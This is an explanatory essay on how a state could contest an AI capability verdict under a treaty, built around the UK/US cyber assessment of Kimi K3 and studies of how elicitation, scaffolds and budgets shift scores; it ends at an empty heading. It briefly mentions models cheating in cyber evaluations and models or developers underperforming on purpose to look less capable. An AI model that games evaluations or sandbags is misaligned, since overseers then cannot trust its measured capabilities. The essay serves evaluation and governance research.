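# Contesting an AI capability verdict over elicitation, scaffolding and sampling choices

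## What a capability verdict is and how it is produced

A capability verdict is a formal finding that an artificial intelligence (AI) model has reached a threshold, the level of capability at which an agreement's obligations or penalties begin. For example, two governments might agree that neither will release a model able to break into a company's network without human help. The evaluator, the body that runs the tests and reports the result, usually gives the model this task under controlled conditions and records what happens. If the evaluator finds that the model has reached the threshold, the state responsible for the model becomes the accused state.

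The accused state may accept the test log but dispute the settings. For example, the evaluator may report that the model completed an attack on a simulated corporate network, from gaining access to stealing data. The state may answer that the evaluator gave the model tools no ordinary user has and a computing budget no real attacker would pay for, then ran it many times and counted the run that worked. Both accounts can be accurate, because a model's score always depends on the test conditions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and concluded that the scores are "protocol-dependent", meaning that they vary with choices such as how long a model may work and how often it may submit an answer.

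No treaty body appears to have issued a capability verdict so far. Rules on AI have often relied instead on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Compute is easier to count than capability, but a developer can get around a limit on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer could train a large "teacher" model above the limit, never deploy it, and use it to produce a marketable model that stays below the limit. The paper concludes that controls tied to training compute "must eventually be supplemented by capability-based or output-based evaluation". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise calls evaluations a more direct measure of progress in capabilities than compute thresholds.

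### The Kimi K3 assessment

The closest real case is a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. A week later, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found K3's hacking ability significantly below that of the leading US models. The two bodies applied no treaty and accused nobody of a breach, but they followed the same steps a verdict would require and gave numbers for most of them.

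The main test here was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated network in which experts arrange hosts, services and deliberate weaknesses so that one break-in leads to the next. It has 32 steps across four subnets and about 20 hosts, and the agencies estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the steps as checkpoints in a largely sequential chain. The attacker starts with reconnaissance and web exploitation, then steals credentials and moves from machine to machine. Later steps include reverse-engineering software and compromising the company's software build pipeline, and the last is removing data from the network. The later checkpoints require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 17 of 32 has probably done less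 than half the work.

K3 had 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). It reached step 17 on average and completed every step in one attempt. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model and the previous leader among models that anyone can download, averaged step 11. The leading US models averaged step 28.5.

The agencies also ran K3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32%, compared with 76% for the leading US models. K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can hijack the target, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

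The agencies ran only a selection of their cyber tests on K3, fewer than on the models they compared it with, citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Their overall estimate of K3's ability is therefore based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

### From a threshold to a score

A threshold begins as a sentence in an agreement, such as "able to attack a corporate network without human help". The evaluator has to choose a test for it, and the choice can decide the outcome. K3 would have scored zero out of 41 if the test were arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, but it finished once on the range. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even a robust finding that a model "scores below Y on a specific risk evaluation" doesn't settle whether the rule deals with what the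 states were worried about.

The agencies themselves state how The Last Ones differs from a real attack. The range has no active defenders or defensive tooling, and it does not penalize actions that would trigger security alerts. Its builders included a path that leads to the end. The model also starts with network access, which a real attacker would have to gain first.

The set-up comes next, starting with which model is under test. A name is not enough to identify it. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic. The earlier one could not finish a range called Cooling Tower, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The later one was the first model to solve both of AISI's ranges, McFadyen and colleagues report. In October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said that it had reduced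 the new model's offensive hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A finding about K3 would not apply to K3.1 Pro without a new test.

The evaluator must also decide how to handle safeguards, the refusals and filters meant to keep a model from helping with an attack. When a model refuses a task, the evaluator learns little about how well the model could do it. In the K3 comparison, the agencies switched off the system-level safeguards that public users of the US models encounter. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or the network attack.

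The rest of the set-up is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, extra computing or further training to get a model to show what it can do. A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. McFadyen and colleagues used a common design in their main experiment. The model reasons about the task and writes a command, the scaffold executes the command and returns the output, and the model decides what to try next. When the accumulated text passes 130,000 tokens, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier turns. They kept the elicitation simple to establish a lower bound on what general methods can draw out of a model.

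Evaluators can go much further than that in tailoring elicitation to a particular model, but they don't always do so. AISI did not pursue model-specific elicitation in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it acknowledges that its set-up therefore "likely slightly underestimates" what such models can do.

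The inference budget limits how much computing a model may use on a task, usually measured in tokens, turns or money. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads, writes and reasons through. A long attack uses up this kind of budget quickly because the model has to keep rereading its own history. AISI says a 100-million-token run on a range costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

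Once the set-up is fixed, the evaluator starts the attempts. Each attempt is an independent run, with nothing carried over from earlier runs. The evaluator also chooses what to tell the model during a run. In the cyber runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the testers told the model whether it had completed the task but gave it no signal of partial progress. Telling a model during a run whether its answer is correct is called oracle feedback.

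Scoring a range is mostly mechanical, since the evaluator counts the milestones the model reached. But a model can reach a milestone by a route the builders never intended, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Before a completion counts towards a verdict, someone ought to read the transcript, which records everything the model read, wrote and did in that attempt.

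### From a score to a capability

In the last step, the agencies inferred from K3's single completion that the model is "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", provided that someone directs it to do so and gives it initial network access. AISI had written almost the same sentence about Mythos Preview, which finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, but described that model as "at least capable".

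A genuine completion shows that the model could do the task on that range under those settings, but a failure shows much less. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed there after getting stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI also notes that when a model stalls on The Last Ones, the record of its progress alone does not show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not sustain a long operation.

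It is harder to say how much one completion in ten attempts proves, and the question is partly statistical. The Decoder interpreted the result as showing that K3 has the capability but cannot use it reliably. That seems a fair description of the ten attempts, but it does not settle whether a treaty should count such a capability.

Suppose from here on that a treaty requires a verdict. Its threshold is "can complete this range unaided", the range is The Last Ones, and the evaluator has the results of K3's ten attempts. The wording alone supports a decent case for a verdict against K3, since it finished the range once, autonomously. China would be the accused state, as Moonshot's home, and could point out that one of the two testing agencies belongs to a government whose science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, as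 The Decoder reported. The United States would have to answer for its own models. Mythos Preview had finished the range before K3 did, and the most capable closed models in the agencies' earlier testing finished it in six and seven attempts out of ten.

Three terms in this wording are open to dispute. "Can" does not specify how often the model must succeed. "Complete" sets no budget, so a run that uses 100 million tokens counts the same as one that uses ten million. It is also not obvious that a model is "unaided" when the evaluator has supplied a scaffold and a foothold in the network.

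### Who can run the test again

How far the two sides can settle such arguments by experiment depends on their access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through an interface the developer controls.

When the agencies published, Moonshot planned to release K3's weights within four days, by 27 July. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot released them, under a licence that permits use and modification. A state that doubts the agencies' ten attempts can therefore make ten of its own. If K3 costs about as much to run as the models AISI priced, ten attempts would cost less than $1,000. Hardware is the bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to host K3 independently, because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters.

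The challenger would also need the test. The agencies describe their benchmarks as a mix of public and private and identify ExploitBench as public, so the range is presumably private. Without access to the range, a state can rerun the model on its own networks but cannot repeat the measurement behind the verdict.

Open weights also help the accuser. An evaluator or a third state can remove K3's safeguards, train it further on hacking tasks, and present the improved version as evidence of the original's latent capabilities. The accused state can no longer comply by withdrawing the model, because copies may already be running on private systems that no one can monitor.

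The owner of a closed model controls most of the evidence about it. Testing the US models with their system-level safeguards off presumably required their developers' cooperation, and a developer facing penalties from a foreign evaluator has little reason to cooperate. Testing the public product without permission is a poor substitute. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise the tester from the prompts or IP address and spoof the results. Scher and Thiergart observe that developers often modify a model between outside evaluation and release, so even a cooperative owner can dispute which model the evaluator tested.

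### What verification proposals expect of model testing

Older arms control had more reliable evidence for settling disputes of this kind, because satellites and sensors take physical measurements that trained experts can independently validate against objective standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws this contrast and finds no analogous method for detecting an AI system's potential harms in advance.

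Proposals for verifying AI treaties nonetheless give model testing a role. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists it among 28 candidate mechanisms, as a way to detect unexplained capability gains at organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors. According to Scher and Thiergart, an evaluation between states would require that the evaluator has the right model. The developer must be able to keep its weights secret, and the evaluator its test prompts. The test must also measure what its designers intended.

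They think secure enclaves (protected hardware that runs a computation its operator cannot read) nearly solve the first two requirements in theory for basic evaluations, though they doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They are much less hopeful about the third, writing that the science of evaluations is "still in its early stages". Baker and colleagues, whose framework has a "Prover" demonstrate compliance to a "Verifier", also describe existing evaluations as limited and leave improving them to others.

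Scher and Thiergart worry most about failures that make a model look weaker or safer than it is. This can happen when testers lack the resources or access to draw out its full ability, when nobody has yet discovered a technique that would do so, or when the developer or the model itself underperforms on purpose. An accused state makes the opposite argument, that the evaluator's settings made its model look too strong.

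## Which objections can overturn a verdict and which cannot

An accused state's most obvious response is to test the model itself and publish a lower score, but that alone does little to weaken the verdict. If K3 genuinely completed the range once under the agencies' settings, it can do so under those settings, however badly it does under others. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a success a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much. They argue that tests cannot supply an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell when testers have drawn out everything a model can do. A model that fails today may succeed with further training or a better scaffold. For example, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one set of software flaws from 5% to 71%.

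### How little a failed rerun proves

Chance makes a verdict harder for the accused state to overturn. Suppose China runs K3 ten more times on an identical copy of the range and it never finishes. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten straight failures will occur about 35% of the time. By a common statistical rule, which *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies to models' reasoning ability, a run of failures with no successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 divided by the number of attempts. After 128 failures, that limit is about 2.3%, and a model with that success rate would still have a one-in-five chance of succeeding at least once in the evaluator's ten attempts.

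China would need roughly 600 straight failures to push that chance below 5%. At AISI's prices for a 100-million-token run, those runs would cost between $28,000 and $51,000 in total, which a state can easily afford. But unless China had used the evaluator's exact set-up, the evaluator could answer that China's scaffold was worse. A large gap between the two results is still worth investigating, since it suggests that the set-ups differed in some way neither side has identified.

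### Objections to the success itself

To overturn a success, the accused state has to show that something was wrong with the run or that the run does not bear on the threshold. The nonprofit evaluator METR listed several ways a success can mislead in its 2024 elicitation guidelines. The automatic scoring may be wrong, the model may have memorised the solution, or it may have made a lucky guess. Luck could plausibly explain a multiple-choice answer but hardly a 32-step network attack. On memorisation, METR advises evaluators to collect specific evidence, such as extensive verbatim quotation from an existing solution, before discarding a high score. An accused state should expect to meet the same standard. It could also show that the evaluator tested a different version of the model, or that a person intervened during the run.

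Some verdicts may count successes that the model never achieved. METR separates "real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, from "spurious" ones that a small fix would remove, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators may repair a spurious failure and rerun the task, but METR also lets them count the run as a success without rerunning it. That is sensible for a company estimating its own risk. In a dispute between states, however, the accused state can fairly demand the rerun, because a success of this kind is only a prediction of what the model would have done.

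A precautionary finding is open to a similar complaint. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and EU safety rules, says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A treaty could adopt the same precaution, but such a verdict would rest on an absence of evidence, and new evidence from the accused state could properly change it.

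The accused state can also question whether the test result shows that the model reached the threshold. Many evaluations use proxies, tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. OpenAI notes that failing some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has. If a proxy is easier than the real activity, failing it is stronger evidence than passing it, provided the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. The Last Ones range simulates a weakly defended network, so it would be an easier proxy if the threshold concerned the "reasonably hardened targets" in OpenAI's second cyber tier. The imagined treaty avoids this problem by naming the range itself in the threshold.

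### Four claims a verdict can make

Treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what capability means, as Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position*. "Can complete this range" could mean at least that K3 can do it at all, that K3 does it reliably, that an actor with stated resources could get K3 to do it, or that K3 does it better than some reference model. The strength of the usual objections depends heavily on which of these the verdict means.

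| Claim | Objection to tools and prompts | Objection to budget | Objection to attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task at all | Fails, unless the tools did part of the task | Fails | Fails, unless luck could explain the success |
| The model does the task reliably | Limits the claim to the set-up tested | Limits the claim to the budget tested | Can succeed |
| An actor with stated resources could get the model to do it | Succeeds if the actor could not obtain or build them | Succeeds if the actor could not pay | Succeeds if the actor could not try that often |
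| The model exceeds a reference model | Succeeds if the reference model had worse ones | Succeeds if the reference model had less | Succeeds if the reference model had fewer |

Even the claim that a model can do something at all needs a cutoff, since random guessing would eventually solve some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, the chance of a correct answer in one attempt, from capability, whether a correct answer is within the model's reach. The paper treats a question as within reach if the chance per attempt exceeds a small value, typically between one in 1,000 and one in 100. K3's observed rate of one in ten is well above that, although ten attempts are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Pointing to the nine failed attempts does not help China rebut the claim that K3 can do the task at all. Its objection to the tools would succeed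 only if the scaffold had supplied something like a ready-made exploit, rather than just passing commands back and forth.

The nine failures matter a lot if the claim is about reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that attempts ten tasks four times each. In one case, the model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. In another, it solves nine of the ten tasks on some attempts, but none on all four attempts. The average score could be the same in both cases, even though the model can solve more tasks in the second case and is less reliable on them. If the treaty required success in half of all attempts, K3's record would be strong evidence that it fell below that threshold, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed at most once in only about 1% of ten-attempt tests.

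An objection that the test was unrealistic mainly concerns the claim about an actor. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that realism depends on who the attacker is. A budget that is unrealistic for a lone amateur may be trivial for an intelligence service. The number of attempts to allow also depends on the attacker. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, an actor has about a 5% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

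Zhang sorts actors by six attributes, including technical skill, money and time, and divides money into five tiers, the lowest being less than $1,000. Ten K3 attempts would probably cost less than that, so an objection to the token budget would fail for almost any attacker a treaty might name. China could base a stronger objection on the failed attempts, since a real attacker whose first try alerts the defenders may not get nine more.

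In a comparison with a reference model, the accused state has grounds to object if the evaluator elicited the two models unequally, but not if it elicited both strongly. The state could argue, for example, that the evaluator spent months tuning a scaffold for the state's model but ran the reference model with default settings, and that the difference in scores therefore reflects the difference in effort.

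A threshold defined relative to other models creates a further difficulty, because it changes whenever a better model appears. The EU's AI Act, for instance, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* avoids this in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons by comparing the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021.

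### Three standards for elicitation

Whatever a verdict claims, the evaluator has to decide how hard to try to elicit the model's capabilities. It could elicit as much as it can, elicit what a realistic actor could, or test every model with one fixed protocol. An accused state can call any of these approaches arbitrary, easy to evade or soon out of date, but those criticisms do not apply equally to all three.

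The case for maximum elicitation is that an agreement about dangerous capabilities concerns what could happen, and someone will eventually find whatever the evaluator missed. METR argues that people may train a model further if its weights are public or stolen, and that even without the weights, many users will try many prompts and tools. The gains from elicitation can also be substantial. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which they were comparable to multiplying training compute by five to twenty. OpenAI follows much of this standard in its *Preparedness Framework*, using its highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It also fine-tunes the model if it plans to release the weights.

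Maximum elicitation is the hardest standard to evade. A developer can adjust a model to fail particular tasks while keeping the underlying ability, and METR says that active elicitation makes this kind of gaming harder. The objection that the standard is arbitrary is more serious, because the result depends on the evaluator's skill. AISI concedes that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, so two honest evaluators could reach opposite verdicts.

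The line between eliciting a capability and teaching it is also unclear. An evaluator who trains a model on enough hacking exercises has arguably built a new model. METR's guidelines limit this by having evaluators improve their methods on one set of tasks and take the score from another. The guidelines also aim only for the performance that "moderate amounts" of effort could reach. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

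Results from maximum elicitation also go out of date. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capability and reassesses as techniques improve. A company can accept this, but under a treaty, a state whose model passed in spring could be in breach by autumn without having changed anything.

The actor standard ties the test to the harm that the agreement is meant to prevent. Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what humans can get out of a model, though they think risks from a model acting on its own are different because it might use abilities that no tester found. For misuse, then, a failed attempt to elicit a capability means more than it does under the general rule. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this "human-bounding elicitation", in which a red team, a group of testers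 playing the attacker, stands in for the people who might misuse the model. If the team is more capable than those people and still fails, those people would probably fail too. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably be more skilled.

That argument is an accused state's best chance to use a negative result. If the threshold names an actor, and a team plainly stronger than that actor tries in good faith and fails, the failure is evidence against the verdict. It would outweigh a prediction that the actor could succeed, but not a genuine success within the actor's means. However, the accused state has little reason to try hard, so an outsider would need to check that it did. METR suggests that a third party read the transcripts and confirm that each failed run comes with an explanation.

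The EU has written the actor standard into a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI. The code's safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to matching the elicitation abilities of relevant misuse actors and the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolds or tools. The Commission's page for the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), still has the July 2025 version, and neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek is among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) nevertheless uses the elicitation clause to compare eight developers, three of them Chinese.

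Both of the code's matching requirements are minimums. Signatories promise "at least" state-of-the-art elicitation and must minimise the risk of under-elicitation, but the clause sets no upper limit, so it would not support an accused state's complaint that elicitation was excessive. The state might do better to object on grounds of external validity, which the code requires separately and which a developer can help to show by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

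The actor standard is arbitrary when developers describe the actor vaguely, as they usually do. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies and found undefined phrases such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either cyber or mass-casualty weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because it listed elicitation methods without linking them to what attackers could do. The US startup Magic was more specific in its 2024 policy, which described a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of compute. An accused state can check an evaluator's spending against a description like that.

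Some actors are hard to describe. Barnett and Thiergart note that information about the most a state's own hackers can do is classified, so a threshold that refers to state attackers is likely to cause a dispute that neither side can settle in public. The actor standard also goes out of date, though more slowly than maximum elicitation, because attackers learn from published research. Redwood recommends repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve, but this assumes that the developer still controls the model and can respond to a worse result, which is not true of K3.

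Under a fixed protocol, every state knows the test conditions in advance, can run the test on its own model before release, and can see that its rivals face the same conditions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list what such a protocol would have to specify about the system under test, including its exact version, configuration settings, tools and token limits. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. A fixed protocol formalizes this dependence by making the agreed configuration part of the threshold.

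The choice of protocol is still somewhat arbitrary, since one scaffold may suit some models better than others, but the parties have at least agreed to it. Evasion is a bigger problem, because a developer that knows the exact scaffold and prompts can tune its model to do badly with them. Protocols also become outdated, and treaties change slowly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) went through four versions between February and May 2026, the last of which revised a threshold. Anthropic could make those changes alone, but states would have to negotiate theirs, and some would know that their own models were close to a threshold.

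The actor standard is the strongest candidate for misuse thresholds, provided the treaty states the actor's skills, money and time in numbers. A maximum standard makes sense mainly for open weights, because nobody can undo their release, and for dangers that do not depend on a human attacker. Comparing models requires a common protocol, or at least equal elicitation effort.

### How the incentives reverse

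A company that sells a model usually wants a high score, so it is likely to complain that the testers got too little out of the model, for example by using an old scaffold or stopping the run too soon. A state accused of exceeding a capability limit has reason to complain that the same kinds of choices got too much out of it. One company can have both motives. Moonshot advertised K3.1 Pro's reduced hacking ability, but it still has an interest in showing that its models can carry out long programming tasks.

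An accused state also has an incentive to supply the evaluator with a version of the model that underperforms.

The existing rules on elicitation mostly guard against scores that are too low. METR, for example, says researchers must not choose which runs to exclude or repeat in a way that lowers the total score, and it treats a significant drop as evidence of gaming. That rule suits a developer testing its own model before release. A rival state's evaluator may be tempted to push the score up, and METR's rule would not stop it from rerunning only the failures. A treaty would need a rule against pushing scores in either direction, such as requiring evaluators to decide whether to exclude a run without knowing if it succeeded.

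States can also change sides. The United States might defend strong elicitation in a case against K3 and attack it in a case against Mythos Preview. States can therefore agree on a standard more easily before they know whose model will be judged first. Zhang similarly proposes that developers record their assumptions about the attacker, and the elicitation that follows from them, before running the tests, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial.

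### What the threshold has to say

The results from The Last Ones show how much a verdict depends on the wording of the threshold. If the threshold is one completion in ten attempts of 100 million tokens each, with an agreed scaffold, both K3 and Mythos Preview meet it. Neither would meet a threshold of five completions, but the most capable closed models in the agencies' earlier tests would, with six and seven.

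Suppose instead that the threshold is whether five criminals with $50,000 and a week could get the model through the range. At $85 a run, they could afford more than 580 attempts, so at least one would almost certainly succeed even if K3's true success rate were only 1%. K3 would cross the threshold if they had enough computing capacity to run those attempts within the week. If the threshold is a reference model's performance, K3 is above it if the treaty names GLM-5.2 but below it if the treaty names the leading US models.

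People can agree on what happened in K3's ten attempts and still reach different answers. If the treaty specifies only "can complete this range unaided", whoever hears the challenge will have to choose a reading after the results are in, when each side already knows which reading favours it.

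## Objecting to the tools, prompts and scaffold

When an accused state calls the testers' tools unrealistic, it is usually objecting to the scaffold, the software around the model. The complaint has some basis, because a model can pass a task with one scaffold and fail it with another. Whoever judges the complaint has to work out how much of a success came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

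### One task, turn by turn

Suppose a model has to fix a bug in a software project. The scaffold sends it the bug report, instructions and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a command that searches the code for an error message. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer and returns the output, perhaps shortening it to fit. On the next turn, the scaffold sends the whole exchange again with the new output added, because the model keeps nothing between calls. The model opens a file, edits a line and runs the project's tests. One test fails, so the model reads the error and corrects its edit. It then saves its work to the project's history and reports that it has finished.

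The scaffold still has to submit the repair to the grader. If the model has already saved its changes to the history and the scaffold collects only unsaved ones, it will submit an empty file, and the grader will record a failure on a bug that the model fixed. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ReCreate* that models often lose points this way on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. Adding a step that makes the model inspect its changes before submitting raised the pass rate by over 2%.

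*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold, which it calls a harness, into six parts. These control what the model observes, what stays in its working text, how the loop runs, which actions the model can take, where it stores its work, and how the system catches errors. Guo, Hao and colleagues argue that an agent's performance is a property of the model and harness together. An accused state could cite them to object that a verdict about "the model" wrongly attributes this performance to the model alone. But nobody can attack a network with a bare model, so a threshold about attacks has to allow for some scaffold.

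### What a prompt or a memory can change

Even a formatting instruction can change a score. CAISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in mathematics using a prompt from its developer, Z.ai, which asks for an explanation, a short exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt. The prompt contains no mathematics, so it probably helped by making the model set out its reasoning or by making the final answer easier for the scorer to find.

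GLM-5.2 narrowly beat DeepSeek V4 Pro on two of three mathematics benchmarks with the prompt, but would have trailed on all three without it if DeepSeek's scores had stayed the same. A few lines about layout could therefore decide whether a model meets a threshold based on comparison with other models. However, Z.ai wrote this prompt, so it could hardly call it unrealistic.

Memory can matter far more. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on unfamiliar turn-based games without telling them the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The other uses a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

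At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 98.6% with the adapter. At medium effort, the scores were 38.6% and 98.4%. The adapter runs also cost less, about $19,000 against $48,000 at medium effort, so the higher score did not come from spending more on computing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

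OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the earlier model's top score of 99.9%. Constantin (2026) goes too far in the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter returned the model's own earlier reasoning and contained nothing about how to win the games. If a treaty verdict depended on whether GPT-6 Astra can solve them, the adapter result would be good evidence that it can.

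### The GAIA study

ARC Prize compared two set-ups, while Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on the same questions. GAIA is a benchmark of 466 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 139 questions with public answers, 53 from the easiest of GAIA's three levels and 86 from the middle one. Each model attempted each question three times with each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. Starace published the predictions before collecting data and marked the answers with GAIA's official scorer.

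The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is the loop from the bug-fixing example. In the three-role scaffold, the same model serves as a planner that divides the task, an actor that carries out the parts, and a rater that reviews progress and decides whether to revise or stop. The plan-first scaffold has the model write a complete plan without tools, then starts afresh and has the model carry out the plan.

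The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56% on the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold. If a treaty had set its threshold at 70% on those questions, the choice of scaffold would have decided the verdict. Starace cites a similar earlier result from Pimpale and colleagues, in which stronger elicitation raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62%.

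No scaffold was best for every model. With the plan-first scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86% on the harder questions, the highest score of any combination, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 23% on the easier ones. The choice of scaffold made little difference to GPT-5.5, whose best and worst scores were at most 6 points apart at either level. Gaps that small are weak evidence that one scaffold is better, since the best of three noisy scores will beat the worst even if the scaffolds are equally good.

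Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Results on the easier questions fitted this prediction within Anthropic's family of models, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so Opus, the strongest, depended on its scaffold the most. Three models from one company cannot establish a general trend, but these results are reason enough for an evaluator not to assume that a strong model will show its ability in whatever scaffold is available.

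Two more predictions did poorly. The three-role scaffold was predicted to beat ReAct on the harder questions, but did so clearly only for the Claude models. The plan-first scaffold was predicted to help with tasks that involve reading files, but helped in only one of ten comparisons, and that advantage disappeared once Starace corrected for a software defect.

In this study, the more elaborate scaffolds did better than ReAct with fewer tool calls, which an accused state might not expect. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, the three-role scaffold about 9 and the plan-first one about 6. When a tool call went wrong partway through, ReAct runs still ended in a correct answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for the three-role scaffold and 51% for the plan-first one.

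The 28-point gap reflects differences in both the loop and the tools. ReAct ran with its original tools, so it had a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool, and it had no text editor. Only the three-role and plan-first scaffolds had identical tools. Their estimated effects for Opus on the harder questions were nearly the same, so the tools may explain a good part of the 28 points. But the loop can matter by itself, since Haiku did clearly worse on the easier questions with the plan-first scaffold than with the three-role one.

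The other weakness is that some runs crashed because Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own published software could not read. This happened mostly to Opus and Sonnet in the two structured scaffolds on the harder questions. Counting the crashed runs as failures lowered the better scaffolds' scores and hid much of their advantage.

| Model | Gap on harder questions, counting crashed runs as failures | Gap with those runs left out |
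|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points | 6 points |

Starace treats the right-hand column as the corrected reading, which in effect assumes that the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the others. If the crashes happened mainly on difficult questions, the true gap for Opus is between 14 and 28. Either way, a bug unrelated to the model's ability changed the result by as much as many real differences between models. A state that tests its own model and reports a low score should expect to be asked about crashed runs.

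Scaffold effects may matter less when a verdict ranks models. Starace cites work by Ndzomga on 33 scaffolds, in which scores changed with the scaffold but the order of the models stayed stable. An evaluator can rely on this finding only if every model in the ranking had the same scaffold.

### When help invalidates a success

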